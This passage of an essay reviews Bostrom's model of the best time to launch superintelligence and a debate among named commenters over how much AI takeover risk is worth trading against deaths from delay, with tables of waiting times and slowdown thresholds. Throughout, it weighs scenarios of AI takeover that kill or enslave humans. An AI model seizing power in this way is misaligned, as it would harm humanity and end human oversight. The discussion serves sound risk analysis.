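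Survival can also lower the limit if the survivors' lives are bad enough. One reader objected that Bostrom leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Suppose half of humanity survived a takeover and lived for 1,400 years, each year as bad as a year of good life is good. The limit would then be 65 per cent, well below the limit if everyone died.

The reader whom Bostrom had corrected about the 97 per cent risk thought the footnote undermined the whole argument. If *x* is the share of people who die, the condition treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Yet the reader thought the gamble was worse for anyone who cared even slightly about future generations, because under the plan the surviving 3 per cent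 could have children and rebuild. Bostrom answered that actively killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the results were the same. He added that the plan would distribute years of life very unequally.

His answer explains why someone might reject the plan and still accept the gamble. It doesn't address the reader's other point, that the condition leaves out one reason to fear the gamble, which is concern for humanity's future. For someone with that concern, a takeover with survivors is less bad than extinction, but how much less depends on whether the AIs would let the survivors rebuild.

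### How long to wait

Humanity can also launch superintelligence later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

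or no time at all if this is negative. Put simply, people should wait as long as another year of safety work adds more to their chance of reaching a long life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away.

The table below gives the waits if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
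|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra centuries of life are far in the future, while the danger of dying at launch is near. A better life after launch shortens the wait. Risk aversion lengthens it, though not by much in Bostrom's medium case, where twice as many years of life are about 1.7 times as valuable. On the assumptions in the last row, people who start with a risk of 50 or 80 per cent would launch while the chance of killing everyone was still about one in five.

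The best wait before launch is longer when safety work reduces risk at a moderate rate than when it does so very slowly or very quickly. With a 50 per cent risk today and no discounting, people should launch at once if safety work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, because waiting achieves too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it removes 10 per cent a year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90 per cent, because the work is soon done.

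People who ran the calculation again each year would not be told to wait forever, as one reader worried, because the risk is lower each time. After a year, the 50 per cent risk has fallen to 45 per cent, and the best wait has fallen from 9.4 years to 8.4. Even so, Bostrom does worry that real people might keep putting the launch off.

A more serious problem is that Bostrom gives everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. About 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to wait several years without much danger. With the real death rate, rising slowly as today's population ages, the eight-month wait in the first row becomes roughly ten years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 7. Ten years is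 still short to people who want a pause lasting generations, but the longer wait weakens the case for hurrying.

A small concern for future generations has a similar effect. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader rebuilt the basic model and calculated how long people would delay launch if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent, and people would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120.

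### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have a system capable of replacing human experts but haven't yet released it, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In his more detailed model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for another year, and more slowly after that. The first two periods together roughly halve the risk.

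Bostrom advises building such a system quickly and then pausing ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If the system is five years away, the risk today is 50 per cent, and safety work done before it exists removes 5 per cent of that risk a year, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If people could also choose how quickly to build it, the best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

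Part of this follows from the schedule Bostrom chose. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress at the end but doesn't measure how large it would be. The plan also requires developers to stop just when their system has become most valuable. Bostrom notes that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, so even if it used its whole lead for safety work, it would get less than the 1.3 years.

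Bostrom lists many ways a longer pause imposed by governments could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. One critic replied that most of these describe a failed pause, since a proper one would cover chips and algorithms too. That is true of the ideal policy, but governments deciding whether to attempt a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

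Medicine could improve without superintelligence, which would let people wait longer to build it. Bostrom finds that the best pause can grow from a few years to several decades if death rates fall sharply beforehand and people discount the future only slightly. A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he covers progress in AI safety in great detail. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine or cryonics would be good reasons for delay, but pointed out that progress against ageing has been slow.

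### Whether people now alive would take the gamble

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks Bostrom leaves out much of what living people want. Many want their children to have happy lives or don't want the world to end, and not only because this would lengthen their own lives. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible outlook and wanted to see what follows from it.

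Habryka criticized the view much more harshly, comparing it to that of someone who would kill any number of others to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had adopted it, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified to hear that everyone would become infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations large debts.

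Both are probably right, since people can care much more about themselves than about their descendants and still consider the end of humanity a disaster. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which values all possible future lives, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Most people's values lie between those assumed in his two papers, so they can't rely on either to decide how long to wait.

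In May 2025, Greenblatt and Barnett tried to quantify those ordinary values in the discussion of Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Barnett said it was reasonable to save billions of lives even if this raised existential risk by a tiny amount. Greenblatt replied that, all things considered, about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk would be acceptable to avoid a year's delay. Barnett's later *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) defends faster development mainly for its benefits to people alive today.

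Most of that 0.1 comes from the risk that the world changes for the worse during the delay. Greenblatt imagined that the United States was already taking strong action against misalignment, and put the chance of a shock such as a major war at about 1 per cent a year. After such a shock, AI might be developed under a worse government. If the shock raised existential risk by ten percentage points, for example, each year of delay would add 0.1 points. If ordinary deaths were the only harm from waiting, Greenblatt would accept only 0.002 points of extra takeover risk to avoid a year of delay.

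Greenblatt guessed that common-sense values also imply a figure of about 0.1, because people care more about their children and about humanity having a future than about defeating ageing. Barnett thought the figure was closer to 1. He pointed out that societies spend vastly more on medicine than on preventing extinction, run up public debt and have fewer and fewer children. Another commenter thought even 0.1 was too high and suggested 0.01, doubting that any government would knowingly accept a one in 1,000 chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

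Spending is hard to use as a guide here. Greenblatt observed that people spend very little on research that explicitly targets ageing, which by Barnett's method would suggest that they hardly mind dying of old age. Barnett replied that much of medicine slows ageing under other names, as anti-smoking campaigns do by preventing lung damage. Greenblatt largely accepted this, but still guessed that people would weigh the death of a child or young adult five to ten times as heavily as an old person's. Governments' behaviour is also hard to interpret. They tolerate a substantial risk of nuclear war, and Greenblatt suspected that they might refuse both to speed up AI if that added a danger and to slow it down to remove the same danger.

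If some people would survive a takeover, the common-sense figure is higher, because a takeover that kills fewer people is less bad. Greenblatt thought this would raise the figure at most threefold, because it is hard to argue for a death toll below a third of Greenblatt's own estimate. The commenters' guesses about ordinary values range from 0.01 to 1, a hundredfold difference.

### Counting only deaths

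Counting only deaths avoids these arguments about values. If 0.7 per cent of humanity dies in a year of delay, and AI would otherwise have saved all of them, the delay has to save at least as many people from takeover to be worthwhile. It must therefore cut the probability of takeover by at least 0.7 percentage points divided by the share of people a takeover would kill. That is 0.7 points if a takeover kills everyone, 1.4 if it kills half, as Greenblatt estimates, and 2.8 if it kills a quarter.

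Three things could lower these figures, meaning a smaller cut in takeover risk would justify a year of delay. AI would probably not save everyone who would otherwise die in its first year, since new treatments take time to reach people. Current AI systems might also reduce deaths during the delay. And if the risk of takeover is high, some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the takeover anyway. For instance, if takeover has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would kill everyone, the required cut is only about half as large.

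The figures also assume that survivors of a takeover get the same medicine they would have had if AI had gone well. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years and survivors of a takeover get only 40, the survivors lose nearly as many years as the dead. A year of delay must then cut takeover risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, even if half of humanity survives. But if AI adds only 20 years to a normal life, a person who dies during the delay loses 20 years, while the average person killed in a takeover loses 60. A cut of about 0.23 points is then enough if a takeover kills everyone.

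### A five-year slowdown

Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown of five years or less is feasible and could easily halve the risk, mainly because it would allow far more safety work. The table shows how high the initial risk of takeover or existential catastrophe must be for such a slowdown to be worthwhile at each exchange rate. The calculation assumes that the slowdown lasts the full five years and halves the risk.

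| Value placed on a year without delay | Cut needed over five years | Starting risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points (Greenblatt, without outside shocks) | 0.01 points | 0.02% |
| 0.01 points (another commenter, on governments) | 0.05 points | 0.1% |
| 0.1 points (Greenblatt, all things considered) | 0.5 points | 1% |
| 0.7 points (deaths only, takeover kills everyone) | 3.5 points | 7% |
| 1 point (Barnett, on common sense) | 5 points | 10% |
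| 1.4 points (deaths only, takeover kills half) | 7 points | 14% |

Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 22 per cent chance of takeover is high enough to support the slowdown in every row of the table. But a person who puts the chance at 10 per cent and counts only deaths should support the slowdown if a takeover would kill everyone, and oppose it if half would survive.

About 290 million people would die of ordinary causes during the five-year slowdown. At Christiano's 22 per cent risk of takeover, halving the risk would save about 900 million people in expectation if a takeover kills everyone, 450 million if it kills half and 225 million if it kills a quarter. The slowdown therefore saves lives overall if a takeover would kill more than about a third of humanity. Greenblatt's estimate is above that level, but a reasonable change in the numbers could reverse the result.

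One participant in the 2025 discussion considered a case in which delay doesn't reduce the risk. Someone who cares only about people now alive might still want to wait indefinitely if AI would kill enough of them. The participant guessed that ordinary people would choose to wait once expected deaths reached somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent of humanity. Using Christiano's estimate of the chance of takeover, expected deaths are 22 per cent of humanity if a takeover kills everyone and 11 per cent if it kills half. The first figure is just above the participant's range and the second is near the middle of it, so here too the number of survivors could change the decision.

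Barnett rejects the assumption that a slowdown would halve the risk. He doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would lower existential risk by more than a tiny amount, though he acknowledged giving little justification for this in the discussion. In an example he gives elsewhere, a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 0.1 points a year. Halving a 22 per cent risk in five years lowers it by 2.2 points a year, which is 22 times as much. By comparison, each point is worth only twice as much if a takeover kills everyone as it is if a takeover kills half of humanity. Better evidence about what safety researchers could achieve in five extra years would therefore do more to settle the dispute than a better estimate of how many people would survive.
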